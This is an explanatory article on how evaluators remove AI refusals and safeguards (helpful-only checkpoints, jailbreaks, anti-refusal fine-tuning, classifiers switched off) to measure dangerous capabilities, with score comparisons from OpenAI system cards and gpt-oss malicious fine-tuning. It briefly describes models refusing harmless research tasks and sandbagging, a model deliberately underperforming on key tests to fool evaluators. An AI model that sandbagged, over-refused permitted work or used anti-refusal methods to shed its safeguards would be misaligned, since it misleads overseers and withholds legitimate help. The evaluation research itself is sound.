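# Helpful-only models and safeguard removal in tests of AI misuse and AI research ability

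## Why evaluators test models that do not refuse

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers normally keep these versions to themselves and use them in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how much a model could help someone do things such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The public version refuses many of the questions on these tests, so its score reflects its willingness to answer as well as its ability. An evaluator who wants to measure ability has to remove the refusals first. Developers also test how well their models do AI research, where refusals are supposed to be rare. Anyone comparing a model's dangers with its usefulness needs to know how much removing refusals changes each kind of score.

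### Where refusals come from

A language model starts as a base model, trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. If the sample answers decline requests for help with nerve agents and the raters reward declining, the model learns to decline them too. A refusal here means that a model declines a request because of its safety training, whether or not it could have fulfilled it.

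Companies also put external safeguards around the model: filters, monitoring, and classifiers (separate AI systems that check its inputs and outputs). A classifier's block can look just like a refusal to a user, but the difference matters to an evaluator because switching off the classifier does not remove the refusals trained into the model itself.

Training a model to refuse doesn't have to remove what it learned about chemistry, and the evidence is that it mostly doesn't. For *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from Meta's open-weight Llama-3 family to be helpful-only. Refusals fell sharply, while accuracy held steady on WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge.

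There is some evidence about how refusal works inside a model. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to their chat versions. The chat models refused 90% on average, but the base models already refused 48%. In two of the three base models, refusal depended on a single pattern of internal activity, the same one as in the chat version, and suppressing that pattern ended nearly all refusals. This suggests that refusal can be turned off separately from the model's knowledge. However, the third base model, LLaMA 1 7B, did not respond this way, and all three are very small by current standards, so the finding may not apply to models in general.

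### Score as compliance times ability

A simple model covers most of what follows:

**score = compliance rate × ability when complying**

The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model attempts, and ability when complying is its average score on those attempts. If a refusal scores zero, the model's average score across all requests is, by definition, the compliance rate multiplied by ability when complying. The Safety Gap Toolkit, software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards, uses a version of this formula.

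A recent test shows how much the first factor can affect a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on, unwritten knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%, or 54 questions, so Astra held back on 16. If those 16 earned nothing in the raw score, Astra attempted 44 questions (73%) and got 38 of them right (86%), and multiplying those two rates gives the raw score of 63%. The raw score is below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as its warning line for this test, and the adjusted score is above it.

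Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound, since the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, instead left out refused questions and scored the rest. This directly measures the model's ability, but only on the questions it answered. If it refuses the hardest or most dangerous questions, the score may be a poor guide to its ability on those. Testing a version that does not refuse avoids both problems, because it attempts every question.

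Two models can also score about the same on a knowledge test but differ greatly in how often they comply with harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% on the WMDP-Chem questions. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these and o1 with 10–15%. Multiplying accuracy by compliance rate implies that GPT-4o would give a chemical attacker three to five times as much correct help as o1.

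That multiplication is rough because the two factors come from different kinds of question. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for dangerous-capability tests, goes further and scores knowledge, resistance to attack and harmfulness of answers separately, on the grounds that their units cannot be combined. This is a good objection to mixing scores from unrelated tests, but a weaker one when both factors come from the same tasks, as in the Astra example.

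### Four ways to remove safeguards

Only the developer can switch off a model's external safeguards, for its own staff or for someone it chooses. The model keeps its trained refusals. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, which made the effect of external safeguards unusually visible. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that passed requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organizations, had some of those classifiers switched off. On Anthropic's cyberattack tests, with the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world.

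A helpful-only checkpoint is a saved version of the model that the developer has trained for compliance. Bowen and colleagues point out that ordinary training may never produce one, since developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together. In that case someone has to make one specially. A base model is not a substitute if base models already refuse half of harmful requests. Outside testers can use a helpful-only checkpoint only if the developer chooses to provide it. SecureBio had one for Astra, with OpenAI's classifiers off. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said it had given outsiders a helpful-only or base model with no filters. An attacker would need to steal the weights or have help from an insider to get one.

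A jailbreak is an input that gets a released model to answer what it was trained to refuse. Anyone with an account can try one. Jailbreaking leaves the model's weights, its trained refusals and any external safeguards in place, so the model complies inconsistently. Failed jailbreaks give a tester some evidence about the safeguards but almost none about whether the model could do the task.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing, so anyone with the hardware can do this to an open-weight model. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. They usually screen the training data, but researchers have repeatedly got past the screening, according to Bowen and colleagues. The company can still run external safeguards around a model fine-tuned on its own servers, whereas a downloaded copy comes with none. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can affect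 the model's abilities as well as its refusals.

Outside testers have mostly had the weaker options. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict testers to sending queries and reading the answers, and give them days rather than weeks to work. Yet a company can offer a helpful-only model, or turn off its classifiers, through the same query access without exposing the weights. Letting testers fine-tune the model is a bigger step, and leaked details of which methods worked could help attackers.

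The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It commits signatories to giving evaluation teams, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. It also asks for enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower capability estimates.

### Two kinds of elicitation

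Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting the best performance out of a model. Much of it is general, such as giving the model better tools, more computing time per answer, or better scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. General elicitation can improve how well the model does any task when it complies. Misuse-specific elicitation makes the model comply more often by removing refusals, so it can help only where the model would have refused.

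Some invented numbers show how the two differ. Suppose a model attempts 20% of the tasks on a weapons-related test and 99% of those on an AI research test. It succeeds at 60% of the tasks it attempts on either test, and better tools would raise that to 75%.

| | Weapons-related test | AI research test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released model | 20% × 60% = 12% | 99% × 60% = 59% |
| Refusals removed | 100% × 60% = 60% | 100% × 60% = 60% |
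| Better tools, refusals kept | 20% × 75% = 15% | 99% × 75% = 74% |

Better tools raise both scores by a quarter. Removing refusals multiplies the weapons score by five but adds one point to the research score, so a ratio of danger to usefulness grows about fivefold even though the model's abilities have not changed.

Fine-tuning can make a model more compliant or more capable, for example at virology, and an attacker could use it for both. In the comments under *Base LLMs refuse too*, one commenter held that a helpful-only model is not a full-strength test, because testers need to fine-tune a model towards the attacker's goal to see everything it can do. Another replied that getting past refusals does not require fine-tuning, and that eliciting stronger capabilities is a different matter. Both are right, because the first was describing how to test capability and the second how to get compliance.

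Some underperformance does not fit the formula's division. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists reasons why even a helpful-only model might score below its ability. One is a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, which more helpful-only training would probably remove, because it should show up on many tasks. Another is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. A sandbagging model could do badly only on the few tests that matter most, which would give helpful-only training little to correct. It would also appear to comply, so an evaluator counting refusals would find none and conclude that the model lacked the ability.

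### Two meanings of "inflates"

If two models have the same ability but one refuses some tasks, the helpful-only model will score higher as long as it can do any of the tasks the other refuses. An experiment is needed only to measure how much higher. People who object that testing helpful-only models inflates measured danger sometimes mean this difference in scores.

The objection can also mean that the score overstates the danger in practice. *FUSE* similarly argues that measuring knowledge alone overstates risk, because a model may have hazardous knowledge and still refuse to share it. Whether the objection is fair depends on who can get a model that does not refuse. Almost anyone can get one if the weights are open, so the score is then a reasonable estimate of what an attacker gets. It may even be too low, since attackers can add better tools later. For a closed model with strong safeguards,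 the score overstates what an ordinary member of the public can extract. For example, an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many forbidden requests) for Fable 5, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Some people can still get past the safeguards, including the developer's staff, anyone who steals the weights, and customers whom the company deliberately lets through. OpenAI's program for vetted security defenders raised Astra's completion rate for creating proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a software flaw can be used in an attack, from 2.4% to 92%. The public model's 2.4% would be a very poor guide to the danger from a vetted user who turned out to be malicious or whose account someone had hijacked.

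Bowen and colleagues argue that a model's scores with and without refusals measure different things. The score without refusals approximates the worst case. The score with refusals is only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals might be fine behind a company's interface but clearly unsafe to release as open weights, and an evaluator would need both scores to tell. Who can access a model hardly matters for a particular danger if the model scores low even without refusals. This may be true of online influence campaigns. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was still well below the ability needed to run one on its own.

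### The claim about AI research

Safety training does not target requests to debug a training run or speed up a piece of code, so models should seldom refuse them. The compliance rate on AI research tasks should therefore already be close to 100%, and the formula predicts that removing refusals will leave research scores unchanged while raising scores on misuse tests.

OpenAI's practice fits this prediction. It adjusted Astra's biology scores for refusals but not its AI research scores, such as the 78.05% it reported on debugging real experiments from inside the company. This evidence is only indirect, and the prediction could fail in two ways.

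Models may decline more research requests than one would expect, because some safety research looks like misuse, such as getting a model to deceive or writing attacks on its safeguards. External safeguards can affect research too. Fable 5's classifiers also flagged requests about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news report on the release.

The other possibility is that removing refusals changes ability. The formula treats the two factors as independent, but a helpful-only model is trained differently, and its scores can differ for reasons unrelated to refusals. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On another, about which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. Gaps this small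 may be noise, but refusals cannot explain the helpful-only version's lower score on the first test.

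## OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini before and after safety training

A proper test of this prediction would score one model with and without its refusals, on both dangerous tasks and research tasks. OpenAI came close to this in three system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. In December 2024, it released the card for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers (OpenAI, 2024). The card for o3-mini, a smaller and faster model of the same kind, followed at the end of January (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out in February and covers a web-searching research assistant built on an early version of o3. The cards also give some scores for o1-preview, which OpenAI released before o1.

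All of these models are far weaker than today's, so the differences in score between versions are more useful than the scores themselves, which are now mostly of historical interest.

OpenAI gave the "post-mitigation" version of each model the safety training needed for launch, and kept the "pre-mitigation" version, which lacked that training, for internal research. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI added that it actively trained pre-mitigation models to be helpful, even when a request would lead to an unsafe answer. Pre-mitigation o3-mini was therefore what is now called a helpful-only model.

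Under OpenAI's rules at the time, whether the company could release a model depended on its post-mitigation risk rating. Refusals lowered many of the post-mitigation scores for o1 and o3-mini, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group erred on the side of caution and gave the post-mitigation versions the same risk ratings as the pre-mitigation versions.

These are the clearest cases where OpenAI gave figures for both versions, or where the figures follow from what it published:

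| Test | Model | Before safety training | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Deep research | Above 20% at every stage | 0% at the four physical stages |
| Ordering DNA through a web browser | o3-mini | 92% | 0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Deep research | 62% | 55% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice (WMDP) | Deep research | 90% | 90% |
| Fixing lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | o3-mini | 18% | 23% |
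| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | o1-preview | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-bench), ten attempts | o1 | 27% | 24% |
| Reproducing OpenAI's own code changes | o3-mini | 0% | 0% |
| General knowledge in 14 languages (MMLU), average | o3-mini | 79.6% | 79.5% |

### Biological, radiological and nuclear threats

OpenAI wrote the long-form biology questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. The questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and an AI grader marked the answers against detailed rubrics. The pre-mitigation deep research model, without web access, scored above 20% at every stage. Post-mitigation models reliably refused to answer at the four stages that involve physical work, so their 0% scores there don't measure ability.

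For o1, OpenAI also asked 46 biology experts to judge pairs of answers to these questions, one from a model and one from a human expert who had used the internet. The human answer was one of the three best that OpenAI had collected. Pre-mitigation o1 won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy, 69% on how easy the answer was to understand, and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a lab. OpenAI gave no overall win rates for post-mitigation models because those models consistently refused at certain stages.

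Those impressive win rates come from judgments of written answers, so they don't show that a reader could have carried out the work. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, but could not replace the hands-on laboratory skills that non-experts lack.

In the radiological and nuclear tests, nine specialists held 42 open-ended conversations with pre-mitigation o1 and tried to get help with weapons. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium, after reviewers lowered four that had started at High. Post-mitigation o1 refused every prompt that had received a Medium or High rating.

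Ten specialists then held 123 conversations with pre-mitigation o3-mini. They rated 61 as Low, 54 as Medium and 8 as High, and further reviewers lowered all eight High ratings to Medium or Low. When OpenAI gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the post-mitigation version, every response was rated Low, and most were refusals. Some of that drop would probably have happened without the mitigations, because conversations selected for their high ratings tend to include some that were rated high by chance, but chance doesn't explain the refusals.

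o3-mini received a larger share of Medium ratings than o1 (at least 44%, against 24%), but this is weak evidence that it was more dangerous, because OpenAI recruited the two groups of experts in different ways and the experts chose their own questions.

The format of a test can matter as much as its subject. When OpenAI gave the models multiple-choice questions on the same subject, the gap between the versions disappeared. Both versions of o3-mini did about equally well on a set of 222 questions on nuclear engineering. On 87 harder questions, whose topics included improvised nuclear devices and the theft of radioactive material, o1's scores were stable across its two versions. A model can pick an option without writing anything useful to an attacker, which may be why safety training had little effect on these scores.

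In the DNA-ordering task, the models acted as agents and tried to place an order with Twist, a supplier of made-to-order DNA. Ranger, a software-testing company, had built a harness that let them operate a web browser. With the harness, o3-mini succeeded 92% of the time before safety training and 0% after. Without it, both versions scored 0%. Success therefore required both general elicitation and the removal of refusals. The formula predicts this result, because a zero in either factor makes the score zero.

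OpenAI did not say that post-mitigation o3-mini refused the order, and post-mitigation o1-mini, an older model, completed it 100% of the time with the same harness. Refusal is still the most natural explanation for o3-mini's result, since its two versions did equally well (92%) at using the browser to find the published genome of the Ebola virus. The sample was tiny. OpenAI described the figures as success rates over ten attempts, but ten attempts can't produce 92%, so the number of attempts is unclear.

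### Software engineering and AI research

OpenAI also classed its AI research tests as tests of dangerous capabilities, under the heading "model autonomy", reasoning that a model that can do AI research might help to improve itself. But the tests consist of ordinary technical work, and scores before and after safety training differ little or not at all.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The pre- and post-mitigation versions of o1-preview both scored 41.3%, and post-mitigation o1 scored 40.9%. With 500 tasks, chance alone could move a score by a couple of points, so safety training may have had a small effect, but not one close to its effect on the biological threat questions.

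Better tools affected performance far more than safety training did. The launch version of o3-mini scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple public scaffold, while a near-identical version scored 61% with an internal scaffold that let it edit and debug files repeatedly. OpenAI reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw a similar effect with an early checkpoint of o1. With a basic scaffold, the checkpoint seemed worse than a model already on the market, but with a slightly adapted one it did about as well as people who had two hours for each task.

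MLE-bench is closer to AI research. It contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine learning model for a given problem. An agent gets a graphics processor and usually 24 hours, and OpenAI measured the share of competitions in which it did well enough for at least a bronze medal. Given ten attempts at each competition, post-mitigation o1-preview reached that level in 37% of them. OpenAI reported that this was 10 percentage points higher than pre-mitigation o1 and 13 points higher than post-mitigation o1, which implies rates of 27% and 24%.

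Pre-mitigation o1 scored three points higher than the safety-trained version, which is consistent with refusals lowering scores, but the gap is about two competitions out of 75 and could easily be due to chance. The best-scoring model had been through safety training, and it beat pre-mitigation o1 by ten points, which suggests that other differences between models affected scores more than refusals did.

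OpenAI's most realistic research test used its own pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The agent received a description of a change made by an OpenAI employee and tried to reproduce it, and hidden tests checked the result. Both versions of o3-mini scored 0%, which fits the prediction but is almost no evidence for it. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini followed instructions poorly and was confused about how to call its tools, because it kept trying to use one that didn't exist despite repeated correction. If a model fails every task for that reason, removing its refusals can't raise the score. Post-mitigation deep research later beat o1 by 30 points on the same test, so the tasks were not impossible.

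The closest comparison between o3-mini's two versions is on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, which OpenAI had professionally translated into 14 languages. The two versions' scores differ by 0.2 points or less in twelve of the languages, by half a point in Spanish and by one point in Yoruba. The pre-mitigation version is ahead in eight languages, behind in five and level in German. This is good evidence that safety training didn't affect o3-mini's general knowledge. It's weaker evidence about research ability, because research requires a model to plan and use tools over many hours.

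### Refusals follow how a request looks

Scores on several of the danger tests in these system cards hardly changed with refusals removed, but at least one research-like score did. The cards therefore don't fully support the simple claim that removing refusals raises danger scores and leaves research scores unchanged.

ProtocolQA is one of the dangerous-capability tests on which scores hardly changed after safety training. Each of its 108 questions describes a published laboratory procedure with an error in it and what went wrong as a result, and the model has to say how to fix it. OpenAI used the test to measure skills that a weapon-maker would need, but the questions are ordinary biology and give a model little reason to refuse. o3-mini scored 18% before safety training and 23% after. Refusals can't explain the increase, and a difference of about five questions may be noise. The two versions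 of o1 scored within about two points of each other. On BioLP-bench, another test of lab protocols, both versions of o1 scored 33–34%.

The WMDP result is more surprising, because the questions are about hazardous knowledge. Both versions of deep research got 90% on the 1,520 biology questions. This agrees with Bowen and colleagues' result for Llama models on the chemistry questions. Again, the models seem not to have refused multiple-choice questions.

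Models sometimes scored lower on multiple-choice tests after safety training. On 350 single-answer virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, deep research with web access scored 62% before safety training and 55% after. On Gryphon Scientific's multiple-choice test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, o3-mini scored 68% before, while the post-mitigation version was the only model that failed to beat a 63% expert baseline. OpenAI did not say whether refusals caused that drop, but this is plausible because GPT-6 Astra later held back on many questions of this kind.

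In the persuasion tests, post-mitigation o1 refused to write political persuasion, so OpenAI left it out of that comparison. But when o1 played a con artist trying to get money from another model in a simulated game, the post-mitigation version received a payment in 27% of conversations, three percentage points more than the pre-mitigation version, though it extracted slightly less money overall. In the results for a related game, OpenAI noted that telling a model to play a game doesn't break its policies. A model may therefore agree to manipulate someone as part of a game but refuse to write a short political post.

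Among the tests of AI research ability, the exception is a set of tasks in which a model works at a computer terminal, for example to load another AI model onto a server. Post-mitigation o1-preview often refused to reimplement the OpenAI API, the interface through which other programs use OpenAI's models. OpenAI said these refusals lowered the model's performance on some subtasks. Writing such an interface is routine programming, but o1-preview may have refused because the task looked like copying a company's product.

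The size of the effect is hard to know because OpenAI's chart of these tasks showed only the higher of each model's pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores. That is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do, but it leaves out the comparison that would show how much refusals lowered the scores.

XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, gives a rough idea of how often a model might refuse harmless work. For example, one might ask how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. o3-mini complied with 99% of the requests before safety training and 88% after. When the request depended on a word with two meanings, compliance fell from 100% to 92%. These requests are deliberately confusing, so a model would surely refuse much less often in normal programming, but a compliance rate near 100% on research tasks would still need to be confirmed by testing.

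Removing refusals raises a model's score to the extent that the model treats the tasks as harmful. Models treat most weapons questions as harmful, but not most programming tasks. They don't treat lab protocols as harmful either, even when OpenAI lists them under biological threats.

### How closely the versions match

The comparison would be clean if the two versions differed only in their refusals. They don't.

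The pre-mitigation models still often refused harmful requests, or at least responded safely. OpenAI's standard refusal test measures how often a model avoids giving an unsafe answer to a harmful request. Pre-mitigation o1 did so 96–100% of the time, depending on the category, which is nearly as often as the released version. Pre-mitigation o3-mini did so 90–100% of the time on the standard test and 52–86% on a harder one. These results are strange for models trained not to refuse. They suggest that some of the danger scores may still have been too low, and that the gap between a fully compliant model and the released one may be larger than the system cards show. This matters less for the biology questions, which the pre-mitigation models clearly did answer.

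Besides refusal, safety training also taught deep research to resist prompt injection, in which text on a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model. Text attacks succeeded 1.5–4% of the time before this training and at most about 0.5% of the time after. A model that ignores distracting instructions better might also do better at some long research tasks, which would partly hide any drop in performance caused by refusals.

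Some gaps have no obvious cause. Without the browser harness, o1-preview found the Ebola genome 0% of the time before safety training and 100% after. More refusals after training would have lowered the score. Perhaps the version before safety training was worse at using its tools, but OpenAI offered no explanation. If the score on one small agent task can change by 100 percentage points for reasons unrelated to refusals, the DNA-ordering result, which also comes from one small task, is weak evidence without the other biology results.

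For deep research without web access, OpenAI adjusted the pre-mitigation version's settings and tools by hand to improve its results on SWE-bench Verified and a set of hacking challenges. It did not do this for the post-mitigation version. Any gap between the two versions on those tests would therefore combine the effects of general elicitation and the removal of refusals, and would provide little evidence about either.

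The published error bars understate the noise. OpenAI calculated them by resampling a model's attempts at a fixed set of tasks, so they don't include the variation that comes from which tasks were in the test. OpenAI also warned that the ranges could be too narrow for small sets or for scores near 0% or 100%. Small changes in setup can also shift scores. OpenAI reported 40.9% for o1 on SWE-bench Verified in December and 48% in January, after it had moved to a subset of 477 tasks and may have used a later version of the model. That seven-point difference is larger than any gap on the research tests between a model's versions before and after safety training.

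On several persuasion tests, OpenAI gave no pre-mitigation scores for deep research, reasoning that the model doesn't refuse these tasks, so the released version already shows the most it can do. This is very likely true, but it assumes that safety training affects scores only through refusals, and a comparison would test that assumption.

Even with these problems, the contrast between the long-form biology questions and SWE-bench Verified is too large to be noise. The system cards can't show whether safety training lowers scores on research tasks by a few points, because MLE-bench is too small to detect a drop of that size and o3-mini's score on the pull requests could not have gone any lower.

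### Which versions OpenAI tests now

OpenAI's approach in 2026 depends on the type of danger. Its September card for GPT-6 Astra has two sets of biology tests. The first tests for the "High" level of capability, at which a model could help a novice create a known threat. For this set, OpenAI adjusted the ordinary version's scores for refusals. The adjustment raised the virology score from 55.78% to 63.11% and the score on TroubleshootingBench, a newer test built from experts' unpublished lab procedures, from 48.44% to 63.46%. It added only four points on ProtocolQA, so the model still refuses few ordinary lab questions. The adjustment moved Astra across a warning line on the test of unwritten knowledge, but not on these three tests.

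The second set of biology tests checks whether a model has reached the "Critical" level, at which it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. OpenAI reported results from a helpful-only version for these tests because it had trained its models to refuse in many of these areas. The helpful-only version was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve, with an error score of 12.58 against 13.13. Both versions scored 0% on a test of which proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI is retiring that test.

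For cybersecurity, OpenAI mentioned neither a helpful-only version nor an adjustment for refusals. The model it tested almost certainly did not have the public model's safeguards fully in place. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but the public model completed almost none of the proof-of-concept exploits in the test of OpenAI's program for vetted defenders. Comparing the cyber scores with the biology scores would require knowing which refusals were switched off, and how.

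OpenAI doesn't mention a helpful-only version or refusal adjustment for the AI self-improvement tests either. These tests include a revised MLE-bench with 72 problems and the debugging test on real OpenAI experiments. Most of the work is ordinary engineering, and OpenAI probably saw no refusals worth correcting for. But the debugging test also includes six tasks that require the model to find misaligned behavior or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. If refusals became common on such tasks, an unadjusted score would count them as lack of ability.

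This choice has since become more important. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement but rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, at High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again separates the biology tests for High capability from those for Critical capability.

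SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the new model that outside testers had, all built on the same checkpoint. One had the biological classifiers off, a "railfree" one had neither classifiers nor trained biological refusals, and others had the full production safeguards. This design is better than that of the early cards because it separates the effect of the classifiers from that of the trained refusals.

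SecureBio also found that an early variant with the classifiers off rarely refused to help someone evade DNA order screening, even though its trained refusals should have remained. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who had seen only those would have missed the problem.

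## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

A developer can correct problems that testers find in a closed model, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, but not in weights that others have already downloaded. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could fine-tune the models to stop refusing or to be better at causing harm, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

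Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and tried to make a near-final version of the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are of little use for predicting what an attacker could do after retraining the model.

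In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) divide malicious fine-tuning into two parts. Anti-refusal training makes the model comply with harmful requests. Domain-specific training then builds its skill in a dangerous field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the two separately among the things malicious actors can do with open weights.

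Anti-refusal training raises the compliance rate, which reveals ability the model already has, while domain-specific training adds ability. The finished model's score reflects both effects, but OpenAI also tested a version with only the anti-refusal training, so readers can estimate how much each contributed.

### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data in a dangerous field, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could give it a lot of extra training. The researchers used the same training system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, so their attacker was better equipped than almost any real one would be.

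Training gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, estimated that this would cost $4.2–8.4 million at cloud prices. With a seven-figure budget, the imagined attacker could therefore come close to paying for the original training run, and would mainly lack OpenAI's data and know-how.

The threat model leaves out some people who could make gpt-oss more dangerous. METR, which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The threat model also leaves out the many attackers with less money and skill, but they are easier to account for because their results should fall below the worst case. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)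 identifies more detailed descriptions of possible attackers as an underexplored part of misuse testing.

To stop the model refusing, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had already used this process to make helpful-only versions of other models. An attacker wouldn't need a seven-figure budget to remove refusals, since people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

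For the domain-specific part of the biology training, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal biology datasets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges.

### Where the biology gains came from

OpenAI used four main biology tests. Gryphon Free Response is the set of long-form questions on biological threats that OpenAI had earlier given to o1 and deep research. The tacit-knowledge test has multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench test whether the model can work out what went wrong in a lab procedure.

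Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a summary of the study, lists the scores in its charts. The columns run from the released model to the fully fine-tuned one, and each adds something to the one before:

| Test | Released model | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology data added | Expert baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0% | 62.5% | 66.9% | 71.5% | about 20% |
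| Tacit knowledge | 68.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5% | 22.5% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 36.4% |

The released model scored 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question. Anti-refusal training alone raised its score to 62.5%, about three times the expert baseline, and browsing and biology data together added nine points. Removing refusals therefore accounted for 87% of the total gain. When OpenAI finished its ordinary training, the model already had most of the ability this test measures.

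That 87% depends on the order of the steps. If the researchers had added browsing and biology data first, the model would still have refused every question and scored zero. Anti-refusal training would then have accounted for all 71.5 points. The steps also overlap slightly, since the final biology run included more anti-refusal training, but this probably made little difference because refusals were already near 0%.

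Removing refusals had almost no effect on the other three tests. The tacit-knowledge score fell by one point and the TroubleshootingBench score rose by less than one. The ProtocolQA score fell by four points, or about four questions out of 108, which could be noise or a side effect of the training. Refusals can't explain the drop, because OpenAI found that the model never refused a ProtocolQA question.

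Any large improvement on these three tests had to come from added ability. The only one came from browsing, which raised the tacit-knowledge score by more than eight points. This makes sense because some of the questions require a person to track down particular papers' authors, which web access makes easier. Browsing doesn't fit neatly into either category, since some of the added ability comes from the web rather than the model.

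The biology data helped less. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at debugging protocols, so the researchers built a dataset of protocols with deliberate errors. The final ProtocolQA score was 28.2%, only 2.6 points higher than with browsing alone and less than two points above the released model's. It was far below the 54% baseline and also below the median expert's 42%.

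SecureBio's four tests are a useful check because OpenAI didn't design them. They cover virology troubleshooting, human pathogens, molecular biology and rare expert knowledge. The model's average score was 45.2% with refusals removed, 47.6% when browsing was added and 46.7% when biology training data was added too. The biology data lowered the average on SecureBio's tests by about one point but raised it on OpenAI's own tests by about two. Both changes may be noise, or the model may have learned the style of OpenAI's tests more than it learned biology, since the training data included a set made with Gryphon Scientific, which also helped write two of OpenAI's tests.

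Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model answer each tacit-knowledge question many times and taking the most common answer, which didn't help. They then looked at whether gpt-oss lacked knowledge because OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology data. They gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data hadn't been halved, and the two models did about equally well on biology. They thought this suggested that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they didn't test this, and they list such training among the things that could have raised the scores further.

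### Cybersecurity tests without refusals

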